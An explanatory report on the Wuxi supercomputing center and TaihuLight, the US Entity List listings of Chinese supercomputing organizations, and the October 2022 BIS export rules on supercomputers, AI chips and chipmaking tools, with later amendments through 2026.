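# The Wuxi Supercomputing Center and the October 2022 US Export Rules on Advanced Computing

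## The Wuxi center and the listing of Chinese supercomputing organizations

The National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi is a public computing facility in Jiangsu province, west of Shanghai. It houses Sunway TaihuLight, which ranked as the world's fastest computer in 2016 and 2017. A supercomputer is a very large number of processors wired together to work on one calculation, such as a climate model or the simulated detonation of a nuclear weapon. In April 2021 the US government put the Wuxi center on an export blacklist, which made it illegal to send the center American goods, software or technical know-how without a license. In October 2022 the government issued much broader rules covering any large supercomputer in China, foreign-made parts for listed centers, advanced AI chips and the tools for making chips.

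The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, took both steps. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and "dual-use" products (those with both civilian and military uses). The rules cover what BIS describes as "U.S.-origin and certain foreign-produced commodities, software, and technology", and anything they cover is an "item subject to the EAR". An American network card remains subject to the EAR after it leaves the country. A German dealer who resells the card to China (a reexport) or a Chinese firm that hands it to another Chinese firm (an in-country transfer) has to follow the EAR just as the original exporter did. Many everyday products can go to most buyers without a license, which is BIS's permission for a given transaction. Others need one because of what they are, where they are going,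 what the buyer will do with them or who the buyer is.

The Entity List restricts exports to particular buyers. It names foreign companies, institutes and universities, with their aliases and addresses, and sets a license requirement for each. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that an organization has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to show that anyone broke a law. The committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep an organization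 on the list indefinitely.

### TaihuLight

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2016), several of whom worked at the Wuxi center, describe it in *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* as a joint undertaking of the city of Wuxi, Jiangsu province and Tsinghua University. They list civilian uses: earth system modeling, oil and gas exploration, bioinformatics, drug development, advanced manufacturing and a public cloud service. According to China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2016), the machine was installed at the end of 2015 and Tsinghua has operated it since. None of this appears military, but a paper introducing a computer to other scientists would be unlikely to mention weapons work.

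The machine is built from SW26010s, Chinese-designed processors with 260 cores each and a peak speed of 3.06 trillion operations a second in double precision (64-bit numbers, the usual format for scientific work). Each node has one processor, 256 nodes make a "super node", and four super nodes fill a cabinet. A cabinet therefore holds 1,024 processors and peaks at a little over 3.1 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). The forty cabinets together hold 40,960 processors and peak at about 125 petaflops. The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer* gives the same calculation and puts the cost of research, development and production at about $270 million.

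The 125-petaflop figure is a theoretical peak. On Linpack, the equation-solving test that decides the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking, TaihuLight reached 93 petaflops, almost three times the score of the previous leader, China's Tianhe-2. It did much worse on HPCG, a newer test that depends more on moving data. The Next Platform reported that it reached 0.3 percent of its peak on that test, against about 2 percent for other machines. Still, *China tops global supercomputer speed list for 7th year* (Mcdonald, 2016) reported that TaihuLight was the first computer with only Chinese-designed processors to top the ranking. It led four lists in a row, according to *Sunway TaihuLight*, an online profile of the machine. TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi* lists it in 30th place in November 2026. A later and faster Sunway machine at Wuxi has never entered the ranking.

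### The listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021

BIS listed the Wuxi center later than several other Chinese supercomputing organizations. In February 2015 it listed the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the military university that builds the Tianhe computers, and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. In *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), BIS wrote that NUDT had used American multicore chips, boards and coprocessors to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Anyone could check the claim about components, since Tianhe-2's Intel processors were public knowledge. BIS published no support for the nuclear claim and did not say who believed it.

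The terms were also milder than they would later become. BIS promised to review license applications for the four organizations case by case. Seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, listed in the same document for supporting the Haqqani militant network, faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would refuse an application unless there was a strong reason to grant it. The listing still did harm. Benton's *US Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China* called it a blow to Intel, and Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, recalled that many had expected new Intel chips to lift Tianhe-2 past 100 petaflops well before Wuxi reached that level. Feldman doubted that the listing had changed TaihuLight's schedule, because the machine was already due to get chips from ShenWei, the Chinese family that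 includes the SW26010. In a slide for a US Energy Department committee, Jack Dongarra (2016), the University of Tennessee computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500, summed up the Chinese mood after the listing as "Anything but from the US".

BIS published the most evidence in June 2019, in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). It named Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and NUDT as the three organizations leading China's work on exascale computers, which can perform at a thousand petaflops or more. Sugon, a computer maker, had publicly acknowledged military customers. BIS wrote that Jiangnan belonged to the 56th Research Institute of the General Staff of the People's Liberation Army and existed to support military modernization. BIS added Sugon and Jiangnan to the list, along with the chip company Higon and two Chengdu firms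 in which Higon held stakes. It alleged no conduct by Higon or the Chengdu firms. Sugon was Higon's majority owner, and BIS treated the chain of ownership as the risk. Bloomberg News' *U.S. adds Chinese technology companies to export blacklist* (2019) identified Higon as the Chinese affiliate of the American chipmaker AMD. License applications for all five faced a presumption of denial. NUDT's entry, as BIS reprinted it that day, also carried that presumption, although BIS described the revision as only adding an alias and four addresses.

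Of the listed organizations, Jiangnan is the most relevant to TaihuLight. Dongarra's slides list the ShenWei processor line under Jiangnan, and BIS gave two addresses for the institute in Binhu, the same district of Wuxi as the supercomputing center. So an institute owned by the Chinese military developed the machine's processor family. This is about the best public evidence of a military connection, but it does not show what anyone ran on the computer.

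In April 2021 BIS listed the Wuxi center, the centers in Jinan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers: Tianjin Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. The Shanghai center had supplied TaihuLight's processor, according to Dongarra, and Jinan housed TaihuLight's predecessor, so much of this round concerned the Sunway line of computers. BIS made the same finding about all seven organizations, that they procured US-origin items for work that helps the Chinese armed forces, the country's "destabilizing" military modernization "and/or" its programs for weapons of mass destruction. The "and/or" leaves unclear which of these applied to Wuxi. BIS did not name any computer, product, supplier or military customer. Caixin's *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021) quotes a more general argument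 from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who called supercomputing vital to developing many modern weapons, "perhaps almost all" of them, and gave nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples.

There may be a good reason for the silence. When BIS explained in 2015 why it had taken a German company off the list, it wrote that the committee relies partly on classified and law-enforcement information that the bureau cannot release. Decisions to add a name presumably draw on similar material. Even so, outsiders have to take the case against Wuxi on trust, much more than they do the case against Sugon.

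### What Wuxi's listing required

The center's entry requires a license for "all items subject to the EAR", and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. BIS also ruled out license exceptions, which allow certain kinds of shipment without an individual application.

Since April 8, 2021, an American company has needed a license to sell the center even ordinary hard disks, which it can ship to most Chinese customers without one, and it should expect a refusal. The same applies to a spare cable or a software package, and to a dealer in Singapore or Shanghai with American disks in stock. On paper, selling through a middleman does not avoid the requirement. In 2015 BIS had stated for the Tianhe centers that the requirement applies whether the listed organization is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee or the end user. The only exception was for goods already on their way to a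 port on the day the rule took effect, which could continue to their destination.

### Chinese processors and American parts

BIS listed the Wuxi center over its "procurement of U.S.-origin items", even though the center is famous for its Chinese processors. Processors are only one part of a supercomputer. TaihuLight's nodes also have to exchange data constantly, and the network that carries the data is a major product in its own right.

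Accounts of that network conflict. Feldman called it "a homegrown affair". Officials at the center told Dongarra that it was a custom design, but he remarked to The Next Platform that it looked like InfiniBand, a common type of supercomputer network. He added that it might come from Mellanox, an Israeli-American company that specialized in InfiniBand. Mellanox then claimed the sale, saying in an announcement carried by insideHPC's *Mellanox Technology Accelerates the World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2016) that its equipment connected nearly 41,000 nodes at Wuxi. *PEPS++* (2018), a paper by physicists who had run simulations on TaihuLight, also described the network as InfiniBand. A supplier's public announcement, backed by users of the machine, seems better evidence than the buyer's claim to have built everything at home, so TaihuLight very probably had foreign network hardware. It is less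 clear whether that hardware was legally of US origin, because Mellanox did much of its engineering in Israel.

The 2021 finding covers seven organizations at once, and BIS did not break it down by organization. Three of the seven design chips, work that relies heavily on American design software, so the phrase about procurement may fit them better than it fits Wuxi. BIS was not alleging smuggling, since buying American equipment before the listing was not in itself an offense. Nor did BIS need to mention procurement, because a significant risk of future involvement satisfies the legal test. In 2019 it had listed Jiangnan for its military ownership and mission without mentioning purchases. A machine with Chinese processors can also contain American parts, which mostly resolves the tension, but there is still no public record of what Wuxi bought.

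### Buyers missing from the list

Listed organizations could get past screening by buying under other names, and NUDT is the clearest example. In 2015 BIS said it published its listings without warning because the targets might otherwise set up aliases and change addresses. By 2019 it was reporting that NUDT had gone on buying as "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not on the list. Such purchases were illegal all along, but a supplier who checked the customer's name against the list would have found no match.

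TOP500 credits the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology with building TaihuLight, but that name appears in none of the three rounds of listings. The organization may overlap with Jiangnan, but an exporter could not tell that by comparing names.

A subsidiary of a listed organization was not itself listed unless BIS added it by name, as it did with Higon. Kharon, a firm that sells data on sanctions and trade risk, notes that such companies are well placed to buy for a listed parent. In September 2025 BIS tried to address this with its Affiliates Rule. Under the rule, any entity at least 50 percent owned by organizations on the Entity List, directly or indirectly and counting their shares together, automatically falls under the same restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

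In an example from Kharon, listed company A owns 35 percent of company C and listed company B owns 15 percent. C is restricted because their stakes add up to 50 percent. If C owns half of company D, D is restricted too, even though A and B's combined economic stake in D is only 25 percent. An exporter who knows that a customer has a listed owner must determine the listed owners' combined share, and must get a license if it cannot. The rule does not extend to a listed organization's own owners. Applied to Wuxi, it would cover a company in which the center held half the shares, but not Tsinghua University or the city government. It also would not address the use of a false name.

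The rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it as part of a trade deal with China announced on November 1, 2025 (International Trade Insights, 2025), and the suspension ran from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026. Just before it expired, BIS extended it through January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). As of December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed organization is therefore still not restricted solely because of its ownership. Selling to a subsidiary that acts as a front for its parent is still likely a violation, according to BIS guidance quoted by Kharon, but the seller has to recognize that the subsidiary is a front.

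### Parts made outside the United States

"All items subject to the EAR" does not cover every product. A chip that a factory in Taiwan makes for a Chinese customer is a foreign product, and it is generally subject to the EAR only if a specific rule makes it so. BIS had written such a rule for the telecommunications company Huawei. Under this foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology, software or equipment. BIS did not write one for the seven organizations it listed in April 2021.

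Phytium, for example, designed its own processors and had the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produce them. It delivered 1.5 million in 2020, up from 200,000 the year before, about 80 percent of them to government clients. Caixin, citing a source who had spoken to Bloomberg, reported that the listing would not stop TSMC from supplying Phytium. The Wuxi center was in the same legal position. Exporting an American hard disk to it required a license that BIS would almost certainly refuse, but the Entity List did not prevent a Taiwanese factory from shipping it processors. BIS left this gap open for eighteen months, until it added what the regulations call Footnote 4 to the center's entry.

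## The October 2022 rule on supercomputers in China

BIS closed this gap with a new rule in October 2022. The earlier restrictions depended on who the customer was. The new rule also included an end-use control, a license requirement that depends on what the customer will do with the goods. This control covered anyone building or running a large enough supercomputer in China, even if BIS had not listed them.

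The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) gave mainly military reasons for the rule. It wrote that China was using supercomputers and advanced chips to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles. It also wrote that AI running on such machines was speeding up military planning and logistics and helping autonomous systems with radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS added that China was using AI surveillance tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The only computers it named were the two Tianhe machines from its 2015 finding.

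A size threshold is easier for exporters to apply than a rule about weapons work, because they can find out how big a computer is much more easily than what its users run on it. BIS noted that China deliberately merges civilian and military research, which makes it hard to tell what a product is for.

The rule took effect in stages. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment began on October 7, 2022, the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule, and limits on Americans who help advanced Chinese chip factories followed on October 12. The provisions on supercomputers, AI chips and Footnote 4 began on October 21, two weeks after the release. When companies complained about the short notice, BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

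### What counts as a supercomputer

BIS defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision (32-bit numbers), within 41,600 cubic feet.

BIS illustrates the volume with a rack that measures 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, or 104 cubic feet. 400 such racks would fill the volume and, side by side, cover 6,400 square feet. In a real machine room, the same volume would hold fewer racks, because it may include the empty space between them. It may also include adjacent floors of a building. In principle, an operator could avoid the definition by spreading a machine over a larger volume, but the processors would then exchange data more slowly.

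TaihuLight easily meets the definition, since 32 of its 40 cabinets would be enough to pass 100 petaflops. Those 32 would fit within the volume limit even if each took up 1,300 cubic feet, more than twelve times the volume of BIS's example rack. If BIS had used Linpack scores instead of theoretical peak performance, TaihuLight would have fallen just below the threshold, at 93 petaflops.

Many companies have used Nvidia's A100 chip to train AI models. The number of A100s needed to reach 100 petaflops depends on which of the chip's two double-precision speeds one uses. Nvidia lists 9.7 trillion operations a second for its ordinary cores and 19.5 trillion for its tensor cores, which specialize in multiplying matrices. Reaching 100 petaflops takes about 10,300 chips at the lower speed and about 5,100 at the higher. Reaching the single-precision limit also takes nearly 10,300. BIS's rule refers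 to "maximum theoretical compute capacity", so the higher speed probably applies and the smaller cluster would be enough. Space is unlikely to be a problem, since 5,100 chips spread over 400 racks is about 13 per rack, or fewer than two of the usual eight-chip servers.

The A100 already needs a license for export to China because it is an advanced AI chip, so in a cluster of A100s the supercomputer rule mostly affects the other equipment, such as ordinary processors and servers.

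In 2023 BIS also explained that many computers count as a single system when they have thousands of processor cores working in parallel in the same location, linked by a high-speed connection such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers that work together over the internet across long distances do not count.

### The end-use control

Section 744.23 of the EAR requires a license to export, reexport or transfer certain products with "knowledge" that they are destined for a supercomputer in China.

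Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids the facts, for example by choosing not to ask about a suspiciously large order. Sellers must evaluate what they learn in the normal course of business and look further when something seems wrong, but BIS does not expect them to collect a signed statement from every computer user in China. BIS's examples of warning signs include a customer who makes parts for companies involved with supercomputers and one who has announced plans to build a supercomputer.

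One company warned in its comments to BIS that a Chinese operator could buy a machine below the threshold and quietly enlarge it later with parts from another supplier. The company asked BIS to publish a list of known supercomputers. BIS answered that it would keep adding supercomputing organizations to the Entity List, which helps only with operators that BIS has already identified.

The control covers the development, production, installation, operation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing of supercomputers. It also covers making components for them, so a chip for a server that will go into a supercomputer needs a license too. BIS says the control does not cover merely reselling a finished supercomputer, although a reseller who knows about an illegal export of its parts could be violating a different provision.

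The range of products is narrower. Section 744.23 applies to chips, computers, electronic assemblies and components in certain classes of the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalog of sensitive products. These classes still include many ordinary products. K&L Gates' *U.S. Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule, describes a new class for chips that can perform 8 trillion operations a second or exchange 150 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. That data rate is a quarter of the rate in 3A090, the AI-chip classification. Chips in the lower class need a license if the seller knows they are going into a supercomputer in China, but not merely because they are going to China.

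Some companies thought this went too far. One pointed out that the classes include mass-market products with encryption, so the rule could stop the sale of a standard laptop if someone "used" it in a supercomputer. BIS replied that its definition of a supercomputer had clear technical parameters, which is true but does not address the laptop example.

BIS's answer on data storage was less clear. A company asked BIS to confirm that a free-standing storage unit was not a "component". BIS disagreed, then wrote that such a unit "is not a computer or component of a computer", but said in the next sentence that it does count as a component for part of the rule. The safest reading for an exporter is that storage for a supercomputer needs a license. BIS stated more clearly that equipment for a supercomputer maker's own office network is outside the control as long as nobody uses it to build or run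 the supercomputer.

No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, even for products it would review more favorably if they were going to another Chinese customer. The lack of exceptions matters most for repairs. An American company can usually send replacement parts for an AI server that it lawfully exported to China, but it needs a license to send them for a supercomputer. A company asked BIS to allow exceptions for equipment exported before October 7, 2022, but BIS refused, writing that it "would no longer support the use of these EAR items in China". The control is therefore meant to make existing supercomputers harder to keep running as well as to prevent new ones.

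### Foreign-made parts and Footnote 4

To bring foreign-made parts under the EAR, BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for supercomputers, similar in design to the Huawei one.

The rule makes a product subject to the EAR if it meets two conditions. First, the product must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or a factory must have made it with equipment that is itself such a product. Second, the seller must know that the product will go into a supercomputer in China or help someone build, run or repair one. If the product meets both conditions, the seller needs a license when section 744.23 covers that type of product. Advanced chip factories around the world rely on American design software and manufacturing equipment, so a modern processor will almost always meet the first condition.

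A footnote 4 mark on an organization's Entity List entry triggers much the same test of American technology, but regardless of the product's purpose. If the Wuxi center orders a Taiwanese chip for a computer in its accounting office, the seller needs a license just as it would for a chip in the center's next supercomputer. BIS explained that foreign companies make many of the supercomputer parts that rely on US technology, so more conventional controls would not limit the American contribution enough. From October 21, 2022, for example, TSMC needed a license to keep making Phytium's processors.

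Footnote 4 also covers foreign-made products that go into anything a marked organization has produced, purchased or ordered. BIS reads this very broadly. For example, a company might buy a server from Sugon, which has the mark, and add Taiwanese memory chips for a customer unconnected with Sugon. By the reasoning in BIS's 2023 answers, the chips need a license even though Sugon gets nothing more from the deal, because adding them continues the "production" of Sugon's server. BIS was less definite about investments. A marked organization that merely owns shares in one of the companies involved is not necessarily a party to the sale, depending on the facts.

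BIS gave the mark to 28 organizations that were already on the Entity List. BIS had added sixteen of them, including the Wuxi center and six other national supercomputing centers, in the supercomputing rounds of 2015, 2019 and 2021. The other twelve are six AI or surveillance companies, three universities, two chip companies and a chip institute that belongs to China's state space contractor. The AI and surveillance companies include SenseTime and Megvii, both known for facial recognition.

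BIS's explanation fits some of the 28 entities better than others. It wrote that the computing facilities at "these entities" help to design stealth technology, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. This is plausible for a military university, but BIS offered no evidence that it is true of SenseTime or Megvii, and it seems more likely to have included them because of its concern about surveillance. BIS also wrote that it had listed all 28 between 2015 and 2021, but its own citations show that Northwestern Polytechnical University was added in 2001 and the space institute in August 2022.

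BIS applies a presumption of denial to license applications for everything the Wuxi center might buy. For SenseTime, Megvii and three of the other AI companies, however, it reviews applications for a few kinds of product case by case, including products for detecting or treating infectious disease.

### Five example shipments

Suppose a factory in Taiwan uses American equipment to make an ordinary server processor, well below the AI-chip threshold, and an American company makes a standard industrial pump that can circulate cooling water. Both sellers know where their products are going. The table shows whether each seller needs a license under the Entity List and the supercomputer rules.

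| Shipment | Before October 2022 | Since October 21, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan-made processor to the Wuxi center | Generally no license | License, because of Footnote 4 |
| Taiwan-made processor to an unlisted 120-petaflop project in China | Generally no license | License, because of the supercomputer rules |
| Taiwan-made processor to an unlisted 50-petaflop project in China | Generally no license | No license |
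| US-made pump to the Wuxi center | License, since April 2021 | License |
| US-made pump to an unlisted supercomputer in China | Generally no license | Probably no license |

If the 120-petaflop project reaches that speed in double precision and fits within the 41,600 cubic feet, the foreign direct product rule makes the processor subject to the EAR, and section 744.23 requires the license. This applies even if the operator is a weather service with no military connections, though that could be a good argument in a license application.

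The 50-petaflop project falls below the threshold, assuming it also stays below 200 petaflops in single precision. If the seller knows that the operator plans to expand it to 100 petaflops, the project probably no longer falls below the threshold. The threshold also has a drawback for BIS, since a weapons laboratory could make good use of 50 petaflops. BIS has separate controls on nuclear and military end uses, but those apply only if the seller knows something about the user's work.

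The pump to Wuxi needs a license because the center's Entity List entry covers even simple products. For the unlisted supercomputer, the text of section 744.23 suggests that no license is needed, since a standard industrial pump is not a chip, a computer or a component in one of the listed classes. A pump specially designed for a computer might be. BIS added some doubt in 2023, when a company asked it to confirm that pumps, chillers and similar building equipment were outside the control. BIS did not do so, and wrote that it takes "an expansive view" of which items count as used in development and production. The text of the regulation should carry more weight than that remark, but a cautious exporter would ask BIS first.

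### How many applications BIS expected

BIS forecast that its new license requirements would add 1,600 applications a year for AI chips and related products and five a year for supercomputer end uses.

BIS did not explain the second number, but it might be so low for several reasons. Few sites in China were likely to reach 100 petaflops. BIS had already listed many of their operators, so American suppliers already needed licenses to sell to them and would not have added to the count. A company that expects a refusal also has little reason to apply. The forecast is therefore a poor measure of how much trade the control would prevent.

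### Changes from 2023 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first extended the control to Macau, a Chinese territory that the EAR treat as a separate destination, on January 17, 2023. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), buyers might otherwise have diverted goods from Macau to the mainland, and China was investing heavily in a zone for semiconductor development there.

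In October 2023 BIS widened the end-use control again, effective November 17. It now applies to supercomputers in Macau and in any country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. These include China, Russia and Iran, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. BIS did not change the 100- and 200-petaflop thresholds.

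A Chinese organization that cannot build a supercomputer at home can avoid the whole control by renting computing power from a data center abroad. BIS received a comment about this that year and said it shared the concern but had not yet decided what to do. In November 2026, it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

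BIS has continued to use Footnote 4. In March 2025 it added twelve organizations to the Entity List with that designation. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) connects four of them with China's exascale computers: Henan Dingxin, Nettrix, Suma Technology and Suma-USI. BIS wrote that the four had provided significant manufacturing capabilities to Sugon, which it had listed almost six years earlier. It accused six others, all subsidiaries of the server and cloud company Inspur and one of them in Taiwan, of helping to develop supercomputers for military use. BIS said the last two had developed AI models and chips for defense purposes.

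BIS set a "policy of denial" for the ten supercomputing companies, stricter wording than the presumption of denial that applies to Wuxi. BIS can also move slowly when it has to name each subsidiary. It listed the Inspur parent company in March 2023, two years before it added these six subsidiaries.

The 2022 definition of a supercomputer very probably still applies in December 2026. BIS's latest major rule on advanced computing took effect on November 19, 2026, and amended the part of the EAR that contains the definitions. But BIS's summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes changes concerning data centers, AI chips and chip factories, and no change to the supercomputer threshold.

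Because the 100-petaflop threshold is fixed, it covers smaller clusters as chips improve. Nvidia rates the H100, the A100's successor, at up to 67 trillion double-precision operations a second. At that rate, about 1,500 H100s reach the threshold, compared with about 5,100 A100s.

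## Controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools

The AI-chip control applies whatever the chip is for, unlike the supercomputer rule that BIS issued with it, which applies only when a seller knows where a part will end up. Since October 21, 2022, chips under export classification 3A090 have needed a license for export to China, even if the buyer is a hospital. A companion classification, 4A090, covers servers and circuit boards that contain such chips.

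*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the usual argument for applying export controls regardless of intended use. China's policy is to make its best commercial AI technology available to its armed forces, so a control aimed only at military buyers would miss much of what the military uses.

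### The 2022 test and the A800

Under the original test, a chip needed a license only if it met two conditions. First, it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory. Second, BIS multiplied the number of trillions of operations the chip could perform each second by the bit length of those operations, and the result had to be at least 4,800. A chip could reach that threshold with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If a chip could work at several bit lengths, the highest result counted.

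Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 times 16 is 4,992. Its 8-bit speed of 624 trillion gives the same result. Nvidia advertises twice these speeds for "sparse" matrices, where the chip can skip some of the zeros, but BIS counts only the ordinary speeds. The A100's links run at 600 gigabytes a second. The chip therefore exceeded the arithmetic threshold by 4 percent and met the data-transfer threshold exactly, which suggests that BIS set the thresholds with this chip in mind.

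A designer could stay under the threshold by slowing the links between chips without reducing each chip's computing speed. Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. Slower links hamper training when thousands of chips work on one AI model, because the chips constantly exchange results, but the effect was evidently small. BIS later judged that the slower chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by The Republic of Agora (2025), a website that reposts policy papers.

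CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for relying on link speed and for underestimating how much a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. It adds that manufacturers could understate a chip's link speed or sell chips with adjustable links. Adjustable links were a weaker legal workaround, since the 2022 text also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed. Understating the speed was a better way around the rule, because BIS took its figures from the manufacturer's manuals and brochures.

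### The October 2023 thresholds

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* notes, but kept the test of arithmetic performance, now called total processing performance (TPP). Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800, now need a license regardless of link speed.

BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. Without it, a customer could replace one chip of 4,800 TPP with three small ones of 1,600. These are the thresholds:

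| Classification | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 falls into the stricter class, 3A090.a, if its silicon measures about 270 square millimeters or less. The thresholds below 4,800 TPP apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers, which exempts most gaming chips. BIS also created a license exception that lets exporters ship some less powerful chips after notifying the agency.

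The same rule extended the license requirement from China and Macau to many other countries, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the chips were going. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the control by ordering A100s for its own data center in Singapore, but it could still rent them in someone else's data center.

Companies had complained at length about the 2022 rule. One wrote that it affected tens of millions of components, software products and technologies, each of which someone would have to analyze. Another predicted that smaller firms would unknowingly break the rule or refuse legitimate orders to be safe. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified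 the calculation. It said it shared the concern about disadvantaging American companies.

Supporters expected the rules to keep changing. An analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, wrote in its collection of reactions (CNAS, 2023) that controls would "remain a moving target" and had to, because the technology moves so quickly. The A800 supports that view and shows the drawback of a fixed threshold, since Nvidia had about a year to sell a chip that BIS came to regard as nearly as good as the restricted ones.

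### AI chips made outside the United States

Factories outside the United States make many advanced AI chips, so BIS wrote a separate foreign direct product rule for these chips. The rule uses much the same test for American technology as the supercomputer rule.

The supercomputer rule brings even an ordinary processor under US jurisdiction if the seller knows that it will go into a supercomputer in China. The advanced computing rule covers only products that meet the 3A090 or 4A090 thresholds, but in the 2022 version the seller only had to know that the product was going to China, alone or inside other equipment. A Taiwanese AI chip for a Shanghai bank therefore needs a license under the advanced computing rule but not under the supercomputer rule.

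The 2022 rule also covered designs leaving China. For example, if a Chinese company uses American software to design a chip that meets the thresholds, BIS requires a license to send the design files to a factory in Taiwan, even before any chip is made. BIS justified this by pointing to Chinese-designed chips that had ended up with the Chinese military.

### Chip factories, tools and American workers

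The AI-chip controls would achieve little if China could make equivalent chips at home, so BIS also restricted supplies to its more advanced factories. The 2022 rule covered factories in China that made any of three products:

- logic chips (processors) at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 or more layers
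- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or below

"Nanometers" here is the industry's label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means a newer generation. Newer generations fit more transistors into the same area and use less power per operation.

Sellers needed a license for anything subject to the EAR, even a simple spare part, if they knew it would help develop or make chips at one of these factories. If they did not know how advanced the factory was, the requirement covered only chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, except those for factories owned by companies from the United States and certain friendly countries, which it reviewed case by case.

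BIS also created a new classification, 3B090, for certain machines that needed a license for export to any factory in China. These machines deposit very thin layers of metal, such as cobalt and tungsten, that carry current within a chip. One entry covered equipment that can fill a hole less than 40 nanometers wide, and more than five times as deep as it is wide, with tungsten or cobalt at temperatures under 500 °C, leaving no gaps. Another provision covered supplies for Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment, since they could otherwise have built replacements with American parts.

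Some machines contain no American technology and fall outside the EAR, so BIS restricted what US persons can do with them. US persons, who include American citizens and permanent residents living abroad, need a license to ship such a machine to an advanced Chinese factory, arrange the shipment or service the machine. An American engineer in Shanghai could break the law by repairing a Japanese machine without a license, even if its maker had sold it to the factory legally.

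BIS based this on a law about Americans who support work on weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. The connection between repairing a machine and building a missile is indirect. BIS expected only five applications a year under the provision, compared with 50 for the listed tools and 25 for other supplies to factories.

### Why this matters for Chinese-designed processors

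The AI-chip thresholds hardly affect a computer like TaihuLight. Its SW26010 processor performs 3.06 trillion double-precision (64-bit) operations a second. Multiplying 3.06 by 64 gives a score of about 196, against a threshold of 4,800.

The processors still have to be manufactured, and Footnote 4 largely rules out foreign factories that use American equipment. A Chinese factory does not need BIS's permission to sell to Wuxi, but it does need machines, spare parts and people to maintain the machines. If it makes chips of an older generation than 16/14 nanometers, it can still buy much of this from American suppliers. The center would then get processors that use more electricity for the same work, a serious drawback in a machine with 40,000 of them. A factory making newer chips would fall under the restrictions that BIS introduced in 2022.

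These controls have not stopped advanced chip production in China. In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well beyond the 16/14-nanometer limit. CSIS considers the phone the most dramatic sign that the United States had underestimated China's ability to work around its thresholds. It may be easier for such a factory to supply a supercomputing center than a phone company. TaihuLight needed about 41,000 processors, a tiny order in the phone business, and a state-funded center can pay a high price for each working chip.

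### Changes in 2024 and 2025

BIS published corrections and clarifications to the chip and equipment rules on April 4, 2024. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* describes them as a continuation of the 2022 and 2023 rules. A larger package of rules followed that December.

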